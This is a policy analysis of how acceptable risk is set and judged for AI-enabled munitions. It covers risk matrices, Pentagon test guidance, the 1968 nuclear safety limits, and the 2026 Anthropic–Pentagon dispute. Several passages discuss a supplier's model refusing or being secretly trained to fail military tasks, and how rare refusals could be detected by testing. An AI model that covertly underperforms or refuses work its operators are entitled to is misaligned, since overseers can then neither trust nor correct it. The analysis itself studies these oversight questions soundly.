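Even a good estimate loses information when it goes into a risk matrix. Tony Cox, a risk analyst and the method's best-known critic, published "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" in 2008. According to Talbot's (2018) summary of his argument, a matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, can give identical ratings to very different risks, and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When more frequent hazards tend to be less severe, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random. Its categories are also a poor guide to allocating safety spending.

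The Pentagon's matrix gives very different risks the same rating. A munition that attacks the wrong vehicle once in 1,001 launches and one that does so once in 900,000 both have a Remote probability, and if the mishap is lethal, both are a Serious risk. Over 2,000 launches, the first would make about two such mistakes and the second would probably make none. The severity scale is just as coarse at the top, where killing one driver and killing a busload of passengers are both Catastrophic.

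The matrix can also rank hazards in the wrong order. A hazard with a 2 in a million chance per launch of destroying $10 million of equipment has an expected loss of $20 per launch, and the matrix rates it Serious. A hazard with a 9 in 10,000 chance per launch of destroying $5 million of equipment has an expected loss of $4,500 per launch, but the matrix rates it only Medium. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* gives a similar example from Cox, in which an earlier edition of the standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

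Some critics would replace matrices with fully quantitative methods, and *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) comes from a team that is building one. Such a method would eliminate the reversals, but it would still need an error rate, and 300 flights are too few to estimate that precisely.

Defenders of matrices mostly blame the user. Talbot, for example, accepts that matrices can mislead when their users are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. In a later reply, Talbot objects that the only table of consequences in Cox's paper is poor and that its descriptions of likelihood are inadequate. Better definitions would reduce some of the ambiguity, but they would not prevent the reversal above, which follows from the Pentagon's own dollar limits and probabilities.

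The acquisition executive needs to see the trial results as well as the rating, because almost any affordable series of trials puts the example munition in the same box of the matrix. The munition is rated High if it makes no errors in 300 flights, and also if it attacks the wrong vehicle in 20 of them. For a program with a wide spread of hazards, it is fair to argue that a coarse scale is good enough because the matrix is needed only to determine who signs.

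### What the Pentagon requires of AI tests

The Pentagon's newer guidance on testing AI puts less emphasis on a single score. Instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. Separate documents cover developmental testing, in which engineers check a system against its specification, and operational testing, in which typical users try it under realistic conditions.

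The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Results from particular tests are difficult to generalise because the components' outputs are hard to predict, small changes in the input can alter them, and developers change the system quickly. The guidebook advises involving testers from the start of development and supplementing trials with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about how software behaves. A proof might establish that the navigation software always keeps the munition inside the search area, but it could hardly establish that the classifier recognises excavators, because nobody can define an excavator's appearance precisely enough for a proof.

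For operational testing, the Department of Defense requires a test dataset that the developers never see and that shares no examples with the data they used. The dataset should include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs, and grow over time. For the example munition, it might include imagery of farm machinery from regions missing from the training data. Testers must also define what counts as enough testing, for instance by measuring how closely the test data match the place where the weapon will operate.

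Much of the manual covers things that a count of wrong strikes would miss. Testers must check whether users can predict what the system will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and react in time. They must assess the consequences of errors as well as their number. Survivability tests must include attempts to deceive the AI and corrupt its data. Test plans must record when the models are trained and which version the testers used. Testers are also expected to support safeguards for fielded systems, such as automatic alerts, a way to disengage, and a return to an earlier version if performance declines.

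The manual contains no general pass mark. Each program's requirements determine the scores a model must reach, so the people who write them decide how many errors are acceptable. CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures of a system may not correspond directly to how it performs in operations. A classifier that does well on a laboratory computer may do worse once engineers compress it to fit the munition's small processor, which is one reason the manual requires tests of the complete system.

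The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until test methods for them mature. It would therefore not fully cover targeting software built on a large language model. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed the manual without changes in July 2026. The Department of Defense (2025) issued a separate guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems.

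### When nobody can show the number

After 300 error-free flights, the Army cannot show that the munition's error rate is below 1 in 1,000, and it may not be able to afford another 2,700 flights for every version of the software. It can still reduce the risk without measuring the error rate precisely.

The safety standard ranks such measures from most to least effective: removing the hazard through design, changing the design to reduce it, engineered safety features, warning devices, and procedures and training. For mishaps that could kill, the Department of Defense advises against relying on procedures and training alone. This matters for limits on place and time because an order not to launch near towns is a procedure, which a tired crew can get wrong. A munition can instead have an engineered feature that prevents it from arming outside approved coordinates and shuts it down when its time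 is up.

Limits like these also make the trial results more relevant. If the Army tested the munition over open desert in daylight, it can restrict the weapon to those conditions, and the limit of 1 per cent is then a better guide to what will happen. It can also restrict the targets, for example to groups of moving armoured vehicles, which would exclude a lone excavator. These restrictions also mean that the munition will not attack some real tanks.

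Another option is to field the munition in stages. If the rate were 1 per cent, a first batch of 100 would produce about one unintended engagement before the Army reviewed the results, compared with about 20 for the whole fleet. The launches would also provide evidence from real conditions, provided someone checked what each munition had hit. But staged fielding is unlikely to produce the missing number. Even if the Army used up all 2,000 munitions without a mistake, the upper limit on the rate would still be about 0.15 per cent and the risk would still be High.

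Human confirmation could do more. If the munition sends the crew a picture before it dives, and the crew rejects nine out of ten wrong targets, the upper limit falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, on the border between High and Serious. The Army can measure the crew's error rate fairly cheaply by mixing pictures of excavators into an exercise and counting how many the crew approves. The standard's guidance on software also takes human action into account, rating a defect High if nothing independent stands between it and a deadly mishap, and Serious if one safeguard or human action remains.

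The calculation depends on the crew catching the errors that the software makes. A blurred picture of an excavator under a tarpaulin may mislead both the software and the crew, and a crew that has approved 50 correct targets in a row may stop looking closely. Confirmation also needs a radio link, which the enemy will try to jam. If the link fails, the munition can either break off and lose the target or attack without confirmation, in which case the limit returns to 1 per cent.

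## What can domain experts settle, and what must officials decide?

Engineers can estimate how often the example munition will attack the wrong vehicle, but they have no special standing to say whether that rate is acceptable. So experts usually estimate the risk, and an official who answers to the public accepts or refuses it, as under the Pentagon's safety standard.

Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer and a pioneer of quantitative risk analysis, justified the division between experts and officials on political grounds. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reports his view that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk, and that experts in decision-making positions are a mark of an autocratic society. Yet Starr himself recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people,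 reasoning that people already accept about that much risk in routine living. He left the decision to others, but an engineer who proposes a limit has a lot of influence over an official who has no other figure to use.

### Values inside an estimate

Experts also make value choices before they produce any figure, such as which harms to count. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, lists among the harms damage to groundwater and the distress of living under drones, which can lead children to stop attending school. A safety engineer who counts only strikes on the wrong vehicle has decided, perhaps without noticing, to leave these out.

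Testers make a similar choice if they fly the munition mostly over desert because that range is available, and so learn little about the danger to people who live beside farm roads.

Officials must also choose the safety margin. After 300 clean flights, the upper limit on unintended engagements in 2,000 launches is about 20 at 95 per cent confidence, about 30 at 99 per cent and about 5 at 50 per cent. Statistics can't determine which limit to report, because the right level of confidence depends on how much worse it is to field a dangerous munition than to delay a safe one.

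Testers could preserve the division for the confidence level by reporting all three figures and letting the official choose, which takes one line in a briefing. But a test also involves hundreds of smaller choices, such as how to label a half-hidden tractor or when to discard a flight because a sensor failed. No official has time for all of them, and most officials couldn't tell which ones matter.

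Officials also can't judge an estimate they don't understand. An official who hears "no errors in 300 flights" may assume the risk is close to zero. To make a real decision, the official has to know enough to ask what unit the risk is measured in, where the flights took place and how confident the testers are.

The division therefore seems sound as a rule about who has the last word, but it poorly describes how the work gets done. Experts need to tell officials which of their choices would change the decision, and officials need to settle those choices, preferably before the trials. Blanchard and colleagues recommend grading the knowledge behind each probability as strong, medium or weak. A low probability with weak support can then count as heavily as a higher one with strong support. Ten clean flights over farmland would be weak support, though someone still has to decide how much that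 weakness should raise the risk rating.

### What each kind of expert knows

No single profession can estimate the munition's risk alone:

| Experts | What they can establish | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons safety engineers | How a fault could lead to a wrong strike, and which safeguards would stop it | Wrong strikes by software that has no fault in the usual sense |
| Operators | How crews will use the munition when they are tired, jammed or short of time | Rare errors that no single crew has seen |
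| Testers | How often it errs under stated conditions | Conditions that nobody put in the test plan |
| Military lawyers | Whether a planned use is lawful, and which precautions the law requires | How likely an error is, and whether a lawful risk is worth taking |
| Machine-learning researchers | Which inputs are likely to fool the classifier | What the crew, the fuse and the blast do after a wrong output |
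| Specialists in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | What would follow if it hit a chemical store or a nuclear-armed missile | How often the software would pick such a target |

The most dangerous oversights may happen when these groups don't combine what they know. A machine-learning researcher may know that the classifier relies heavily on a hot engine at the rear of the vehicle. A crew that has served in the region may know that farmers warm up their tractors at dawn, when the Army prefers to attack. Someone would need both facts to see that the classifier might mistake a tractor for a target.

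*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives criteria for deciding when government bodies, AI companies or independent organisations should develop tests of AI models. The paper is about general-purpose models, so applying its criteria to weapons extends them beyond their original scope.

They would first find out who is able to develop a given test, which requires knowledge of the danger, technical skill, security clearance, money and access to the model. They would then choose among the able candidates based on speed and independence. If a capable developer's interests conflict with the public's, they would also want to know whether a public body could tell if the developer's test didn't work.

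Thurnherr and colleagues take their examples from biological weapons. They suggest that government bodies themselves develop the test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because it could require classified information and extensive access to the model. For a test of how much a model helps people who have only unclassified information, they suggest funding several outside groups and perhaps requiring companies to develop tests too.

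For the example munition, the manufacturer could cheaply develop tests with blurred or half-hidden vehicles, and the Army could check them against images the company had never seen. A government test organisation outside the program should probably design the trials with decoys, because these require intelligence about the enemy's methods, a range, and people with no stake in a good score. A university group might struggle to get clearances, but it could review the statistics.

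These criteria concern who develops a test. Developing a test can include deciding how to assess the results, so a manufacturer that designs one may end up defining what counts as an error. The Army also needs enough information to check the manufacturer's work, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* rightly emphasises.

That paper (2026) points out that the developers of advanced AI hold most of the data, logs and model access that evaluators need, and that the organisations deploying their tools rarely get them. An army that buys a closed model is in the same position unless its contract provides for access.

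### The limits of 1968

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case in which an official set numerical safety limits that engineers had to design to. A typical requirement in the mid-1960s limited the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation from component failure to one in a million. The requirement had no agreed unit and could have meant one in a million per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an insider's history of the laboratory responsible for integrating American nuclear weapons.

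Carl Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, a group of military and civilian officials that could impose requirements on the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of designing nuclear weapons. He noticed that if the limit of one in a million applied to each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 implied a national risk of about 1 in 100, which no one in authority could have defended. Sandia's engineers told him they had meant one in a million per accident.

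Walske issued new limits on 14 March 1968, after talks with four of them. The probability of an accidental nuclear detonation could not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident in abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash. For 10,000 weapons, the limit for normal conditions implies a national risk of about 1 in 100,000, which Stevens thinks was probably acceptable. Warheads had a much looser limit of 1 in 10,000 between launch and the final arming signal.

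The Walske criteria, as people now call them, fit fairly well with the division between estimating risk and accepting it. The engineers explained what their number meant, and an official who understood the explanation chose the limits. But the talks were closed, and there is no sign that the public or Congress took part. The same is true of an earlier Defense Department study, which assumed that the public would accept nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* reports that the study recommended a maximum risk of 1 in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 per year for atomic bombs.

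Walske told the Commission, optimistically, that he did not expect the new standards to add time or cost to weapon development. A safety group that Sandia formed the same year concluded that nobody could calculate whether existing weapons met the limits, because too few had been in accidents. Experiments then showed that some basic assumptions about the hardware were false. In fires, for example, circuit boards could melt and create new electrical paths to the parts that set off the weapon.

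Testing could not fill the gap either. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, explains that verifying a failure rate of one in a million would require testing far more parts than the laboratories would ever build. So the engineers changed the design. Barriers keep stray energy away from the detonators. A switch called a strong link lets the arming signal through only if it matches a complex pattern extremely unlikely to occur by accident. A weak link is a vital part that fails early in a fire, so the weapon becomes inoperable before the barriers fail. If two such safety subsystems each fail no more than once in 1,000 accidents, and they fail independently, both fail in no more than one accident in a million.

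The limits were slow to produce safer weapons. As late as 1990, only half the stockpile had the new design, because refitting old weapons was expensive and both the Pentagon and the laboratories were reluctant to do it. The armed forces had also worried that safety devices would stop weapons from working when needed, and the Army had resisted adding them to missile warheads in the late 1950s for that reason.

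Sandia's experts had not all agreed, either. In 1965 a manager withdrew a memorandum by Tom Brumleve, who was pressing for safety reforms, and told him to support his views with specific cases. Brumleve rewrote it, but his department manager judged the support insufficient and declined to approve publication. Brumleve was one of the four engineers Walske consulted, but an official who relies on an organisation's approved reports may not hear from such critics.

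### Why machine learning is harder

Some of this would apply to the example munition. A strong link could stop its warhead from arming in a warehouse fire, but it would not stop the munition from attacking an excavator that the classifier mistook for a target, because the rest of the weapon would receive the same signal to dive as it would for a real target.

A nuclear weapon's safety system can separate an order from an accident because the crew sends a signal that doesn't occur in nature. An AI-enabled munition attacks when an image of the ground matches a target, and many farmyards produce similar images. Engineers can also fit a nuclear weapon with a weak link, a part that melts at a known temperature and disables the weapon, but nobody can list everything that might cause a classifier to detect a tank.

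Adding safeguards also helps less when they share errors. Suppose two classifiers each mistake 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 for armour. If their errors are independent, both will misidentify the same vehicle 1 time in a million. But if they were trained on similar images and the second repeats a tenth of the first one's errors, both will be wrong 1 time in 10,000, a hundred times as often. A second check of a different kind, such as a radar that measures the vehicle's size, would probably share fewer errors with the first, but the Army would have to test how many.

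An official could still set a Walske-style limit for the munition, but the engineers would have no comparable way to show that they had met it. The limit might then encourage them to choose favorable test conditions.

### When the buyer is also the judge

The case for leaving these decisions with existing agencies is strong. The Pentagon has the legal authority to stop a weapon, secret intelligence about enemy decoys, and long experience of how munitions fail. Its leaders also answer to the president and Congress. Other industries offer some support. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine evaluation regimes. According to a summary by Thurnherr and colleagues, public bodies or evaluators they appoint tend to play a larger part where risks are high and information is sensitive, although too much public involvement may make a regime less efficient.

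The main objection is that the organisation that wants the weapon also judges it, which can distort the judgment even when everyone acts in good faith. If a general has promised the munition to a unit by spring, everyone on the program knows that a tester who asks for another 300 flights is putting that date at risk.

Nuclear power is the classic example of this conflict. From the 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed the reactors, and critics argued that it could not do both properly. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It gave reactor licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and energy research and the weapons program to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

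After the split, the people who licensed reactors no longer had the job of making nuclear power succeed. They still depended on the industry's data, and they now had an incentive to err in the other direction. A regulator takes the blame for an accident and gets little credit for cheap electricity, so it may be too cautious. An outside regulator of weapons could have the same bias, since it would not have to fight without the weapons it refused to approve.

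Congress did not create an equivalent regulator for nuclear weapons, so the 1974 reform is a better precedent for power plants than for munitions. The separation for nuclear weapons was weaker. A civilian agency was responsible for the design, and the armed forces were its customers. Sandia's engineers could argue with the Army about safety devices partly because they didn't work for it.

The nearest equivalent for the example munition is the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who is independent of the services and reports to both the Secretary and Congress. This arrangement protects the tests from interference by the Army better than from interference by the Secretary. Greater independence would require a new outside body with security clearances, test ranges and the power to refuse a weapon, which would be slow and expensive to build. Strengthening protections for the Pentagon's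 existing testers seems the more practical first step.

### Are AI developers lowering the bar?

Khlaaf and Myers West are more worried about AI developers. They argue that governments have not agreed how much risk from AI is tolerable, and that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have filled the gap with their own, weaker standards. They say these groups justify the weaker standards by citing an arms race with China and speculative existential risks.

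Much of Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is about terms. In traditional engineering, a *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It shows that the system meets a limit already set. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to help set the targets, which lets the developer choose the standard it then claims to meet. They also object to general tests of what a model can do. Aviation authorities, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general.

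For comparison, engineers rate protective systems on four safety integrity levels. A safety function may fail up to 1 in 10 times it is needed at the lowest level, and no more than 1 in 10,000 times at the highest. If the example munition mistakes 1 in 100 civilian vehicles for armour, its ability to spare them is on the border between the two lowest levels.

This criticism is persuasive for headquarters software built on a general-purpose language model, because a high score on puzzles is little evidence that the program will send a munition to the right village. The claim that developers have taken over setting military thresholds is harder to support. One of the critics' main examples is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that they say evaluated general-purpose models by their capabilities instead of using traditional safety methods. But officials chose that approach, and they still approve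 autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. Developers probably do influence the thresholds, but indirectly, through the tests that officials borrow from them.

The older thresholds were also less strict and less democratic than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. They say American safety limits came largely from broad democratic deliberation, which does not describe Walske's talks with four engineers. The safety standard they cite as defining acceptable risk lets a sufficiently senior official accept even a risk rated High.

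They also reject average human performance as a safety benchmark, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to rely on averages alone, but an official still has to compare the munition with what the Army would fire in its place. Refusing the munition is not safer if the Army would instead fire an artillery barrage that would kill more bystanders.

### Deliberation or speed

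Blanchard and colleagues would widen the group that decides. They distinguish between the *magnitude* of a risk, which experts assess from its likelihood and severity, and a community's *appetite* for it. A forum representing many parties, including armed forces, civilian populations and humanitarian organisations, would deliberate and set tolerance levels for autonomous weapons that combine the two. They concede that magnitude is not fully objective, since experts have to decide how to weigh the factors, but consider it more objective than appetite.

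To make the trade-off explicit, they borrow a formula from legal theory:

*W* = (*I* × *w*₁) / (*C* × *w*₂)

Here *I* is how seriously the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, and *C* is the importance of the military interest in the particular case. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the values the community gives to the principle and the interest in general. A higher result favours protecting the principle. If the weights are equal and everyone agrees that *I* is 4, a humanitarian organisation might put *C* at 2, which gives a result of 2. A government facing invasion might put *C* at 16, which gives 0.25. They disagree about *C*, and the formula can't settle which value is right. Blanchard and colleagues assign no values, partly because any numbers could seem arbitrary.

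Their illustrative risk matrix also shows how a technical-looking choice can settle a question of values. It counts major harm as a "low" risk if the likelihood falls in the lowest band, which runs from 0 to 20 per cent. The example munition, with a 1 per cent chance of a deadly mistake per launch, would be Low on this matrix and High on the Pentagon's. They present the matrix only as a starting point, but a forum that adopted its bands without discussion would unintentionally make a large decision about how much risk to accept.

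The bigger difficulty is deciding who belongs in the forum. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define a global community. A forum might agree on very little if it included the states most likely to use these weapons, but without those states it would have no power over the weapons' use. Wider deliberation could still help within one country, for example to decide which harms its tests must count.

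Secretary Hegseth would have fewer people make the decision, and make it faster. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfectly aligned AI does not quite do what its users intend. The strategy covers military AI generally, including agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth called risk trade-offs "subjective questions" and told the department to approach them as if it were at war.

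Officials are entitled to make this kind of judgement. Delay can also kill, since some soldiers without a munition that can stop a tank column may die while testers look for a one-in-a-thousand error. But Hegseth's statement also contains a factual claim, that delay does more harm than error, and whether that is true probably depends on whether the system is an office assistant or a weapon. Experts could estimate both harms for the example munition. The strategy includes no such estimate for any system.

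Hegseth also listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". In a speech that month, he said that the department now treated barriers in testing as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Some test procedures are surely slow for no good reason, but doing fewer tests means knowing less about a risk, which is different from accepting a higher one. An official who fields the munition after 100 clean flights instead of 300 should at least know that this means accepting an upper limit of about 3 per cent instead of 1.

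Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticises the strategy for measuring success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. That is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact". But the public text requires monthly reports on the speed of deployment and does not call for any measure of errors or unintended harm.

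The strategy also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who was to establish the board, also oversees the minimum thresholds for autonomous weapons, which are not set by statute.

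## Should companies, legislators or other states set limits?

The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a limit that Congress has written into law, make a company sell its software, or release the United States from a treaty. People who doubt that the Pentagon can judge its own weapons have therefore looked to suppliers, legislators and other governments for firmer limits.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

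The sharpest dispute over a supplier's limits concerned Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Most public information about the dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which lists the facts neither side contested.

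In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The Pentagon's negotiator was Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also has to approve autonomous weapons before they are developed.

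Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued partly on engineering grounds, telling Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake might be. He wrote that the proposed limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the military ran its operations. Anthropic also argued from conscience, saying that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". The Pentagon could have tested the engineering claim. The company's values give it a good reason not to sell, but they don't oblige anyone else to agree.

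The Pentagon's objection was mainly about who decides. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies, but that current technology could not support some uses safely and reliably.

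On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Michael set out the reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, and that it had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. If that is accurate, it is the Pentagon's best complaint, because no commander can depend on a phone call to a company during an attack. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the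 formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said "we are very close here".

Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare also covered less than the public argument suggested. According to press reports collected by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), American forces used Claude inside the Maven Smart System during the 2026 war with Iran. Maven finds possible targets and people decide how to act on them, so this was probably not autonomous warfare in Anthropic's sense. If a hurried officer approved a wrong target that Claude had helped to find, the ban would not have prevented the strike.

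### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. The statute in her case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She held that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She added that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

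Her ruling also shows that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage terms. Once Claude is running on a military system, the company cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic must train a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

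On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the Pentagon's action under the other statute, two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. It said the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not reach "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

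The judges disagreed partly because they were thinking about different versions of Claude. Judge Lin's findings concern models already installed on military systems. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, was also worried about the next model. He said at the May hearing that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A department that relies on Claude will want the newer version, and Anthropic could train that version to refuse a military task.

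Testing would address much of this worry. A model that always refused to help plan a strike would fail its first test, but a rare refusal is harder to find. If a model refuses 1 relevant request in 1,000, then 300 test requests have about a 26 per cent chance of revealing it, and 3,000 have a 95 per cent chance. Test requests cost little compared with test flights, so the Pentagon could make 3,000 of them for each new version. The test requests would still have to resemble those that officers make in a war.

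On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports that the company says the ruling puts American firms at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

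On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision seems to have become public by the start of December. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work.

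### What a supplier knows, and what it may decide

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting the government. It argued that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. The institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

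The argument against giving companies the last word is persuasive. Voters didn't elect Anthropic's executives and can't remove its board. A company that can impose a limit for good reasons can also impose one to protect its sales or please an investor.

Company limits are also weak in a competitive market. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI, its main rival, announced a deal with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. That deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a message to his staff as "safety theater". Whether or not those safeguards were adequate, Anthropic's refusal mostly affected whose model the Pentagon would use. Such models would stay out of autonomous weapons only if every capable supplier refused.

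But a supplier knows things that the Pentagon's testers would struggle to find out. The manufacturer of the example munition knows which makes of excavator were missing from the training images, and which misidentifications its engineers noticed but never fixed. If it tells the Army not to launch over building sites, that warning is evidence about the risk, and an official who overrides it should have a reason.

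The US presidential memorandum of June 2026 favors the government over suppliers. It prohibits suppliers from having the ability to disable or alter a system without the government's approval, and directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly depart from its policy.

The ban on unapproved changes is sensible for weapons. A crew can't rely on a munition that its manufacturer can switch off, and an unannounced update would invalidate the Army's testing. But if the manufacturer discovers that its classifier mistakes a common type of tractor for a target, it has to wait for permission to correct the error, so the government needs a quick way to approve urgent fixes.

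The rule about ending contracts is harder to assess because its effect depends largely on what counts as a departure. A company that secretly trains a model to fail at military tasks deserves to lose its contract, but openly stating that a model is not reliable enough for a certain use gives the customer useful information. If officials treat both as departures, suppliers will say less about what their products can't do, and the people who sign for weapons will know less about the risk.

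Governments would do better to treat a supplier's limit as a technical warning. The contract could require the company to list the conditions in which it has not shown that its product works, and an official who wanted to use it in those conditions would have to explain why in writing. The company could still decline to sell. Anthropic seems to have accepted that it might lose the business, since Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

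### Five seconds to decide

Under "all lawful uses", the law is the only limit on what the Pentagon may do with a model, and American statutes contain few limits on autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can change it. Congress has so far mostly asked for information, as in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, and telling a committee about a waiver does not limit how much risk the Pentagon may accept.

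In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress set a firmer rule requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, as long as Congress was notified, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. Each fully autonomous attack would then need a justification, whereas today a weapon that has passed senior review can make such attacks routinely.

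The group argues that people supervise machines poorly under pressure. Operators tend to trust automation too much and check it less when time is short, so they may approve its decisions without properly reviewing them. In one of the 2003 incidents in which American Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. Jamming makes the problem worse, because munitions that can operate without a link to their crew are most useful when jamming prevents the crew from correcting them.

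The Army responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone would have to take a deliberate step before firing. It happened again when a tactical director, meaning only to prepare, ordered the launchers to ready status and the system fired automatically. He either did not know it would fire or forgot under pressure.

This history supports ARI's diagnosis better than its remedy. Five more seconds would not have helped a director who did not realise that he was about to fire. The Patriot would also probably be exempt, because it is a defensive system used when seconds matter. The five-second figure is not well supported either. ARI cites research suggesting that people need about three seconds to gain a minimal grasp of a situation and keep improving up to about seven. But one of the studies it cites tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory, a very different setting from a crew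 looking at a blurred picture of a farmyard. ARI itself says that below ten seconds the difference between automatic and manual control becomes meaningless. The ten seconds in the Patriot case ran from detection to impact, so they are not directly comparable with five seconds reserved for a decision, but five seconds still looks like a thin margin. ARI does describe it as a minimum that guarantees nothing without training and good displays.

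Much would depend on how the rule is worded, as the example munition shows. If the munition sends its crew a picture and attacks after five seconds unless someone objects, it is still an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, and a distracted crew has in effect approved the strike. If it attacks only after someone approves, it needs a working radio link, so commanders would have to waive the rule for most launches where jamming is constant.

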